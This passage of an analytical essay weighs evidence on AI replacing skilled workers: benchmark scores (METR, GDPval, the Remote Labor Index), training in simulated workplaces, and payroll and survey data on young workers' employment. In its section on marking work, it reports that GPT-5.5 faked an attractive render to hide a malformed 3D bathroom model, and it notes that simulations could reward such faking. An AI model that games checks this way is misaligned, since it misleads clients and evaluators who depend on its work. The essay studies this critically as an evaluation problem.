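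The mathematicians are right that AI cannot understand something for a person, but it is still unclear how many people will be paid to understand mathematics. AI may also become good at explaining it. Most other professions have even less freedom to redefine their purpose. For example, a client who wants a correct tax return does not care whether the accountant gained any insight from preparing it.

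### Spending on people when other things are cheap

Some economists expect demand for human service to grow as AI makes other things cheaper. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that spending will move towards a "relational sector", in which the human provider is part of what the customer buys. Richer households spend their money differently, and Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) found in *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* that rising incomes explain most of the long-run shift from farming and manufacturing towards services.

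Whether this protects jobs depends on how easily customers accept a machine instead. Suppose households spend 10 percent of their income on human services, and AI makes everything else ten times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the share spent on human services rises to 26 percent. With an elasticity of 1 it stays at 10 percent, and with an elasticity of 2 it falls to about 1 percent. These figures leave out the effect Comin and colleagues measured, which would raise the share if people wanted more human services as they got richer.

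Musicians might do well because cheaper furniture is not a close substitute for a live concert, but an AI accountant could be a very close substitute for a human one. Demand might also grow in childcare, coaching or hospitality, where many displaced lawyers and accountants would have to start again, often for lower pay.

### One person in front of many machines

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that social roles are conventions, which people can change. Automatic lifts existed by about 1900, but many buildings kept human operators for decades, partly because passengers were nervous without them. Eventually automatic lifts became ordinary and the job almost disappeared. A patient who can't get an appointment with a dermatologist may likewise accept a $4.99 app, because the alternative is no treatment. Competition within a profession can also change a role. If one law firm charges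 half as much because AI does most of its work, its rivals have to explain what clients get for the higher price.

Even a role that survives may employ very few people. Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes on a normal consultation, but only 3 minutes reviewing a prescription from an AI. If two doctors had to review every prescription, as in the company's account of Utah's first stage, the same number of doctors could handle 2.5 times as many patients. One review per prescription would raise that to 5 times, and reviewing only 10 percent of prescriptions would raise it to 50 times. The real figures would be lower, because doctors also answer patients' messages and handle side effects. But most of the doctors who used to write prescriptions might no longer be needed, even if a doctor remained accountable for every one.

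One person can take responsibility for only so much automated work. Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can end up taking the blame for automated systems they had little control over. A sensible doctor might refuse to take responsibility for 100,000 prescriptions after reading only 10,000, and an insurer might refuse to cover a doctor who agreed. Regulators can also require more checking. In a separate Utah pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs, the AI must agree with doctors on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. After that, doctors check random samples each month.

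## The case that AI will replace most skilled work

People who expect AI to replace most skilled workers can agree with sceptics that judges should be human, that some tasks will always need a person and that organisations change slowly. Even if the role of doctor survives, most doctors will need other work if one can take responsibility for work that used to occupy fifty. The argument also does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Nathan Lambert expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff, but still thinks AI could become able to replace most remote workers.

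Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The right comparison is with agents, because an agent can take over a whole piece of work and a chatbot cannot.
2. The tasks that agents can complete are getting longer at a steady rate.
3. Where agents still fail, AI companies can train them in simulated workplaces.
4. Firms can reorganise around agents instead of fitting them into existing jobs.
5. A worker that is cheap and easy to copy will win most of the market even if it makes mistakes.

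Suppose an accountant takes four hours to prepare a tax return, one of them spent looking up rules. A chatbot that answered every question perfectly would still leave three hours of work. An agent that prepared the whole return and left only half an hour of review would let the accountant complete eight times as many. A firm with the same number of returns to prepare would then need about an eighth of its accountants.

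### Amodei and Mechanize

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. His job-loss estimate is narrower than the claim that AI will replace most skilled work, because it covers only entry-level jobs.

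A year later Amodei's emphasis had changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as "changing the narrative", and in the same month Amodei suggested that people would move to whichever tenth of a job AI had not automated. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) saw as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. The two statements are compatible for now, since McCrory was describing the past and the five years Amodei gave run until May 2030, though the early end of his range has already passed.

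The firm Mechanize goes further, with the long-term goal of making it possible to automate all valuable work. When it launched in April 2025, its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu gave its purpose as "the full automation of all work", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI, starting with software engineering. The Decoder reports that the founders admitted AI could not yet fully replace software engineers. They expected the breakthrough to come from massive-scale training in realistic simulations, which does not depend on AI improving itself. Another founder, Matthew Barnett, argues that a richer society would justify the lost jobs.

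Anthropic and Mechanize both profit when customers and investors believe this, so the measurements deserve more weight than the forecasts.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The most widely shared measurement is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half.

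A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model doubled a little less than twice a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of exceeding about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for the previous leader. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long. METR (2026) had just doubled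 the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but there were still only 31 out of 228.

Kinniment and colleagues' November update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach about ten working weeks by late 2027 and two working years by late 2028.

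The trend has held up better under re-analysis than the individual time horizons. METR treats the human times as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, corrected for these and other problems in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, counting the failed human attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer, and the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong.

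Some of the past growth was also easier than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's time horizon could grow from 2 to 30 minutes with little real improvement. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Today's models are far past 30 minutes, so their recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

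The November update also included work that a computer cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work too. METR rated the best models' test designs as "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those of models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". But nobody has a trend line for judgement comparable with the one for coding, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

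### Professional documents and freelance projects

Two other tests cover a wider range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a customer. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer.

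*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best model won or tied 74 percent of these comparisons in February 2026. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's later launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, left out GDPval and gave scores on newer tests. On one of them, AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent and OpenAI's previous model scored 18.1 percent.

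Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do on Upwork, such as animating an advertisement, designing a ring or drawing a floor plan. The projects took a person 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Three judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

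The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Better models explain only part of this sixfold rise. The first agents had an hour and up to $30 for each project, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, up to $150 and a second agent that criticised its work until it accepted the result. An employer could also provide the extra time, money and second agent, so the higher score is more realistic.

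### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85 percent of GDPval tasks but only 6 percent of RLI projects.

| Test | Kind of work | Who decides | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity | Mostly a computer | Half of tasks that take a person about a week |
| GDPval | Reports, spreadsheets and other documents | Experts comparing two pieces of work | 84.9 percent |
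| RLI | Mostly design, video, audio and architecture | People judging as a client would | 15.8 percent |

The difference between GDPval and RLI results probably has more to do with the kind of work than the length of the projects. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while most RLI projects require visual judgement and skill with professional software. On the RLI, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

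A low RLI score is therefore weak evidence that lawyers and accountants are safe. GDPval is closer to their work but is too easy, because each task comes with only the relevant information. The APEX-Agents test gives models tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham report a best APEX-Agents score of 30 percent in February, when the best GDPval score was already 74 percent.

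Test scores also depend on how strictly answers are marked. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. The best score in September was 33.2 percent, by GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A model can score this low and still meet most of the criteria. If each task had 13 criteria, a model that met each of them 92 percent of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks. How close such a model is to being good enough depends on how serious one missed detail would be.

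None of these tests involves a client who changes their mind. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work. The RLI also leaves out physical work, projects that require direct contact with clients, and work whose results take a long time to appear. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

### Training in simulated workplaces

Reed objected that most kinds of work leave few records for AI to learn from. Companies such as Mechanize try to solve this by building simulated workplaces where AI can practise. Suppose an AI company wants a model to learn to close a firm's accounts at the end of the month. An engineer copies the accounting software and an email system, fills them with invented invoices, hides a duplicate payment, and writes a program to check the final figures. The model attempts the task hundreds of times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the actions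 it took in successful attempts.

AI companies can also collect good attempts and train a model to imitate them. Epoch AI says this is more practical when good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable marking program is hard to write. The suppliers do not always know which method their customers use. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments".

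This does not require AI to transfer skills well from one field to another, because a company can build new simulations for each occupation. Building them could also be affordable. If an engineer costs $10,000 a week and takes a week to build each task, 10,000 tasks would cost $100 million. In an occupation with a million workers who each earn $80,000 a year, wages total $80 billion a year, so the training tasks would cost 0.125% of one year's wages.

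Mercor (2025), a supplier that finds experts to create training tasks, describes a project with 100 participants in which, after six months, only 20 could still write a task that the model failed. When Mercor gave the agent more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 could again write tasks that it failed. Mercor concludes that AI training will need people for as long as they can do things that agents cannot. That may be true, but a few thousand experts could write the training tasks needed to automate the work of millions of people.

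Marking the work is a bigger problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its verdicts on older AI models matched those of human judges. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the fault. If a training simulation marked only the picture, it would teach the AI to fake more of them. Simulations should therefore work best where a program can check the result, as in accounting, and worst where only an expert can judge the quality.

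### Cheap, copyable and imperfect

An accountant takes years to train and can work for only one client at a time. Once a company has trained an agent to do the accountant's work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Employers may then prefer the agent even if it often fails, provided that failures are easy to spot.

Projects in the RLI cost clients an average of $633. Suppose a client always tries an agent first, spends $50 checking its work, and hires a freelancer if the work isn't good enough. The table gives a rough estimate of the average cost per project if each agent attempt costs $150 (Fable 5's limit) and if that falls to $15.

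| Agent's success rate | Average cost at $150 an attempt | Average cost at $15 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8 percent | $733 | $598 |
| 50 percent | $517 | $382 |
| 85 percent | $295 | $160 |

At the July success rate, trying the agent first wastes money at the full $150 but saves about 6 percent at $15, even if the agent doesn't improve. If running costs keep falling as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the price could fall to $15 in a year. A low price gets employers to try agents, but freelancers would still do 84 percent of the projects at this success rate, so large-scale replacement also requires a high success rate.

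The averages cover projects that differ in price and in how well agents do them. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and for those the agent would save nothing at the higher price even if it never failed. But clients don't have to use it for every project. The first agents tested on the RLI succeeded mostly with sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, so a client could give them that work and the rest to a person. Replacement would then spread from one kind of work to the next.

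Copying an agent also spreads its mistakes. An accountant who misunderstands a tax rule makes the same mistake for a hundred clients, but an agent could make it for a million before anybody noticed. An insurer can spread the risk of unrelated mistakes much more easily than the risk of one mistake that happens everywhere at once.

### Firms built around agents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take a long time to change. One reply is that AI can spread without existing organisations changing, if new ones take their customers. At an established insurer, a claim might pass across five desks and wait two days at each. An agent that helps each person work twice as fast saves a few hours, but the claim still takes about ten days. A new insurer could have agents handle each claim from start to finish, and employ people only for disputes and unusual cases.

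A new firm that relied on agents from the start could also avoid some of the problem of undocumented knowledge, because it would have a strong reason to write everything down.

This works better in some industries than in others. A software company can start with a few people and a website, but a hospital or a bank needs licences, capital and a reputation, and established firms have most of those. Even a new firm with tidy records will have customers whose affairs are full of things nobody has written down. The reply is a good reason to doubt that offices' slowness to change will protect skilled workers for as long as factories' slowness once did, but it doesn't show when that protection will end.

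### From test scores to jobs

People who post METR's graph online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes this reading, and METR rejects it too. The people METR times are like new hires who know nothing about the project, so an eight-hour task in the test is easier than eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks come mainly from three technical fields. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a computer can't score, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

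Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80 percent success horizons METR's trend implies with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An agent that could handle a 33-hour task in the test would manage only about a one-hour task at OpenAI.

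If that ratio stayed the same, it would only delay replacement, by about 18 months at the current rate, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam concludes that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. This is among the best evidence against the second step of the argument, although Naam had to estimate the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and five months is a short period.

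Even near-perfect benchmark scores would not settle whether AI will replace most skilled work. Brand and Burnham expect AI that reaches such scores to change professions as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Some parts of the work would still hold back the rest, and some roles would still need a person. Whether a profession then employs as many people depends on demand for its work, which benchmarks don't measure.

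Sceptics could reasonably be expected to change their minds if they saw most of the following:

- Agents do about as well on ordinary work inside companies as they do on tests, so that Naam's ratio falls towards 1.
- Agents pass most RLI projects, and do equally well on the kinds of work it leaves out, for less than a freelancer charges once the client has paid for checking.
- Agents do the same job for a year, through changes of plan and difficult clients, and insurers charge no more to cover them than to cover a professional.
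- New firms with a tenth of the usual staff win customers from established ones in several professions.

The first two could happen within a couple of years if progress continues. The third takes at least a year to observe, however quickly the models improve. Someone who objects because of social roles could accept the first three and still wait for the fourth. People who expect replacement should also be willing to change their minds, for instance if agents scored nearly perfectly on the tests and Naam's ratio stayed above 30.

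### Chatbots and agents

People who have used only chatbots may well say that a chatbot could never replace a skilled worker. That is almost true by definition, because somebody still has to ask the questions and act on the replies.

Agents don't have this limit, so the claim can be true of chatbots without being true of agents. Sceptics need separate arguments about agents, such as that they make errors, lack context and produce work that is costly to check. Those arguments are strong now. In July the best agent failed about five out of six freelance projects, and agents still can't do most skilled jobs without a person. But error rates and costs are changing quickly, and people who judge AI only by using a chatbot have no evidence about either.

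## What has happened to skilled jobs so far

In the best American payroll data, employment in the occupations where AI can do most of the work had grown slightly by June 2026. It would be shrinking if AI were already replacing skilled workers on a large scale. Workers in their early twenties have fallen behind, though, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using earlier ratings of how many tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, while employment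 in the most exposed group rose by about 4 percent.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracked the share of American workers in each occupation. Its Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reported that these shares had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That is good evidence against large job losses up to mid-2025, but the shares would hardly change if employers stopped hiring young programmers and kept more of the older ones.

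### Workers in their early twenties

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent. It is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been:

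1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Replacing most skilled workers would produce a shortfall of more than half across all ages, so the gap is far from mass replacement even if AI caused all of it.

Records of new graduates show a similar pattern. The US Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates usually took. For graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

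The Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* found little change in the share of computer science graduates who enter the major's usual occupations. Both findings can be true, because a graduate can become a programmer but work in a lower-paying industry. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates.

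The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse, with a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, with no significant effect among the highest, so these results are weak evidence about skilled work.

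### How fewer hires can hide in the totals

Suppose an accountancy firm has 200 staff. Each year 20 leave, and the firm usually hires 20 graduates to replace them. If it hires only 15, its headcount falls by 2.5 percent without any layoffs. The five graduates it would otherwise have hired don't appear in its records.

Something like this seems to have happened at the firms in the ADP data. Since 2022, fewer workers of all ages have been leaving their jobs. Among the young, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Layoffs therefore can't explain the gap, but hiring can, because hiring rates in the two groups of occupations diverged after 2022.

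The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among these exposed young workers lowers total employment by at most 0.6 percent over three and a half years, which ordinary growth elsewhere easily hides.

The shortfall may spread beyond the youngest workers. People who missed a first job at 23 will have less experience at 28, and employers may later have too few mid-career staff to promote.

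### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

AI is only one of several things that changed after 2021. The US central bank raised interest rates sharply, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and remote work made it easier to send jobs abroad.

Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation removes some of these effects, since a fall in demand for accountants should affect accountants of every age. It doesn't remove all of them, because employers that want to cut staff often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared occupations that were similar in other ways. The table gives their estimates of how much less employment grew for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

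| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| How often employers offer remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, because the occupations that respond most to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the same researchers' earlier reply to critics, concluded that rates affect employment overall but are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt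 software companies.

Over-hiring explains part of the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. Over-hiring doesn't explain the other 17 points, and leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result. But AI cannot have started the fall, which began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

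The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which suggests that offshoring or remote work isn't the main cause. However, Lambert and Schindler, two economists who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found a link between AI exposure and a falling share of young people among new hires.

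Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for it halves the estimated effect of AI, and the remainder could be due to chance. The payroll data cannot show whether this adjustment makes the estimate more accurate. It does if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But generative AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

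### National figures and earlier recessions

The firms in the ADP payroll sample are larger than average and may not represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations grew by about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in a large national survey, the American Community Survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The ADP findings are therefore fairly reliable for private-sector office work and much less so for schools, hospitals and government.

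*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government records of employment by industry. The table shows how employment changed in 21 states between a base year ending in September 2022 and the last quarter of 2025. The figure for older workers in other industries follows from the paper's other results.

| Age | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
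|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13 percent | +9 percent |
| 35–44 | +2 percent | +7 percent |

Employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries by 20 percent among young workers and by about 5 percent among older workers. That leaves a relative decline of about 16 percent specific to the young (0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84). In the monthly national survey behind the official unemployment rate, this decline is about 12 percent up to September 2026, but it shrinks to about 2 percent, and could be due to chance, when Meng and Chen use a different method of averaging.

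They then applied the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. Relative employment of young workers in the industries now most exposed to AI fell by about 15 and 18 percent, long before generative AI existed. This is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the recent fall, because it shows that other shocks can produce the same pattern. But employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both recessions, whereas recently it seems to have risen slightly. The recent decline among young workers is also outside the usual range for periods without a recession.

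Meng and Chen also complicate the claim that hiring is responsible for the fall in employment. A count of all hires includes people who start and leave within the same quarter, while another count includes only those still employed when the quarter ends. The choice of count changes how much of the fall is attributed to hiring and how much to departures. Researchers can't tell from either count whether an employer cancelled its graduate scheme or simply didn't replace people who left.

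### When AI does the task and when it helps

Exposure ratings estimate what AI could do, but Anthropic publishes data on what people actually use its Claude models for. It classifies each use as automation, where the model does the task for the user, or augmentation, where the two work on it together. If AI caused the decline in young workers' employment, the decline should be larger in occupations where people use AI for automation.

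Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. In occupations with higher augmentation scores, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40, with no clear difference for young workers. Newer usage data, up to April 2026, gave similar results for automation.

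Interest rates and remote work can explain the overall decline more easily than they can explain this, since neither should depend on how people use a chatbot. But Claude's users are not typical workers, and Claude itself classifies the conversations. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the national survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to confirm the result.

In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell more steeply in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19 percent. This is only weak evidence that AI caused the declines, because states with heavy AI use may also have many technology companies.

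### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

A more direct test is whether young people's employment fell at the firms that adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including law, accounting, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

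One study compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers who didn't. If pay rose by 5 percent in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero, even if the users had been better paid to begin with. The estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day.

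Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI declined in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But it declined no faster at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots than at those that didn't. This is strong evidence that deliberate adoption of chatbots did not cause the decline up to the end of 2024.

This comparison doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so workplaces that promoted chatbots and those that didn't were less different than they sound. An employer might also stop recruiting because it expects AI to do the work later. Meng and Chen cite an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI did slow their hiring of junior staff. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters partly from job advertisements,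 a method that may pick out firms making deeper changes than giving staff a chatbot.

The Danish survey found much more change within jobs. At workplaces that provided their own chatbots, training and encouragement, 28 percent of workers used chatbots daily and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Up to 17 percent of users had new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of reorganisation, though here it happened with chatbots rather than agents.

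### Programmers, support staff and clerks

Official American surveys include too few people to track young workers in a single occupation reliably. The ADP payrolls and the Danish records are large enough, and they suggest that outcomes differ by kind of work.

**Software developers.** American payrolls show fewer developers aged 22 to 25 than in late 2022. For a while, their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though lower demand for young developers might be expected to weaken it. One explanation is that companies stopped hiring lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average for the young developers who remained. However, Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and others in which adoption of Copilot, a coding assistant, was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

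**Customer support staff.** Employment of young support workers has also declined in the United States. In Denmark, chatbots had no significant effect on the earnings or hours of support staff who used them. In experiments, chatbots have helped inexperienced workers most. This could make beginners more attractive to employers, but it could also let a company answer the same number of calls with fewer beginners.

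**Office clerks and IT support.** Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than others to change occupation, and many of those who switched moved into office and IT support roles. The earnings of chatbot users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Unlike radiology, these roles require no particular qualification, so a person who can do the work with AI's help can take the job. The gains may not last if agents learn to do the whole job, and many clerical occupations in the United States are among the most exposed to AI.

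### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to People Matters, more than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity.

Executives would probably notice if AI had replaced a large part of their workforce, so the survey is good evidence that this was rare, but not that smaller effects were. The same executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, which would be hard to notice in a firm of 100 people. They expected productivity to rise by 1.4 percent but output by only 0.8 percent, which implies that they did not expect customers to buy enough extra to keep all the existing staff busy. Employees instead expected AI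 to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (May 2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found that companies expect only small job cuts overall. Larger companies were more likely to plan cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to plan to add technical jobs. Both surveys were done before the strongest agents of 2026 came out, and executives have no special ability to predict what those agents will do.

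### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

When a company attributes layoffs to AI, AI may already do the work, managers may expect it to do so soon, or they may need the money to pay for AI. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer any of these explanations to admitting a mistake. AI has caused a layoff only if the company would otherwise have kept the worker, and an announcement can't establish that. Checking would require knowing whether the work still gets done, whether AI does it, and whether the company later hires contractors or new staff for it. Outsiders rarely have that information, so adding up companies' announcements gives an unreliable count of layoffs caused by AI.

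Researchers can instead check whether more people from exposed occupations are losing their jobs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) combines California's unemployment insurance claims with measures of occupations' exposure to AI. It found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. By September, the three-month average of these claims had fallen from about 52,200 to 49,900 on the measure of what AI could do, and from 71,800 to 65,300 on the measure of how people use it.

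Unemployment claims rose after 2022 among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI, with sharp increases in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, and were still high in May 2026. AI could be part of the reason, but companies in that region and those industries had also hired most heavily during the pandemic. The figures are consistent with AI layoffs in one region and a few industries, but not with a wave of them across California.

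Workers also report few job losses to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who asked 1,250 American workers in July and August whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent, fewer than 40 people, said yes, while about 9 percent believed AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Workers may not know why their employer let them go. Neither this survey nor the insurance claims can count graduates whom nobody hired, since they have no lost job to report and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance.

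### What the data miss about recent agents

The strongest evidence so far is for changes in how people work. There is moderate evidence that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, and the evidence suggests that it had not replaced many experienced workers by mid-2026. But these findings mostly concern chatbots and early agents.

| Evidence | Latest data |
|---|---|
| Danish pay and hours | December 2024 |
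| US employment by industry | Last quarter of 2025 |
| ADP payrolls | June 2026 |
| US monthly household survey | September 2026 |

The Danish records end before agents were common in offices. The ADP data end in the month Anthropic released its Mythos model to the public, before GPT-6 Astra came out. None of the main studies can therefore measure how these systems affect employment.

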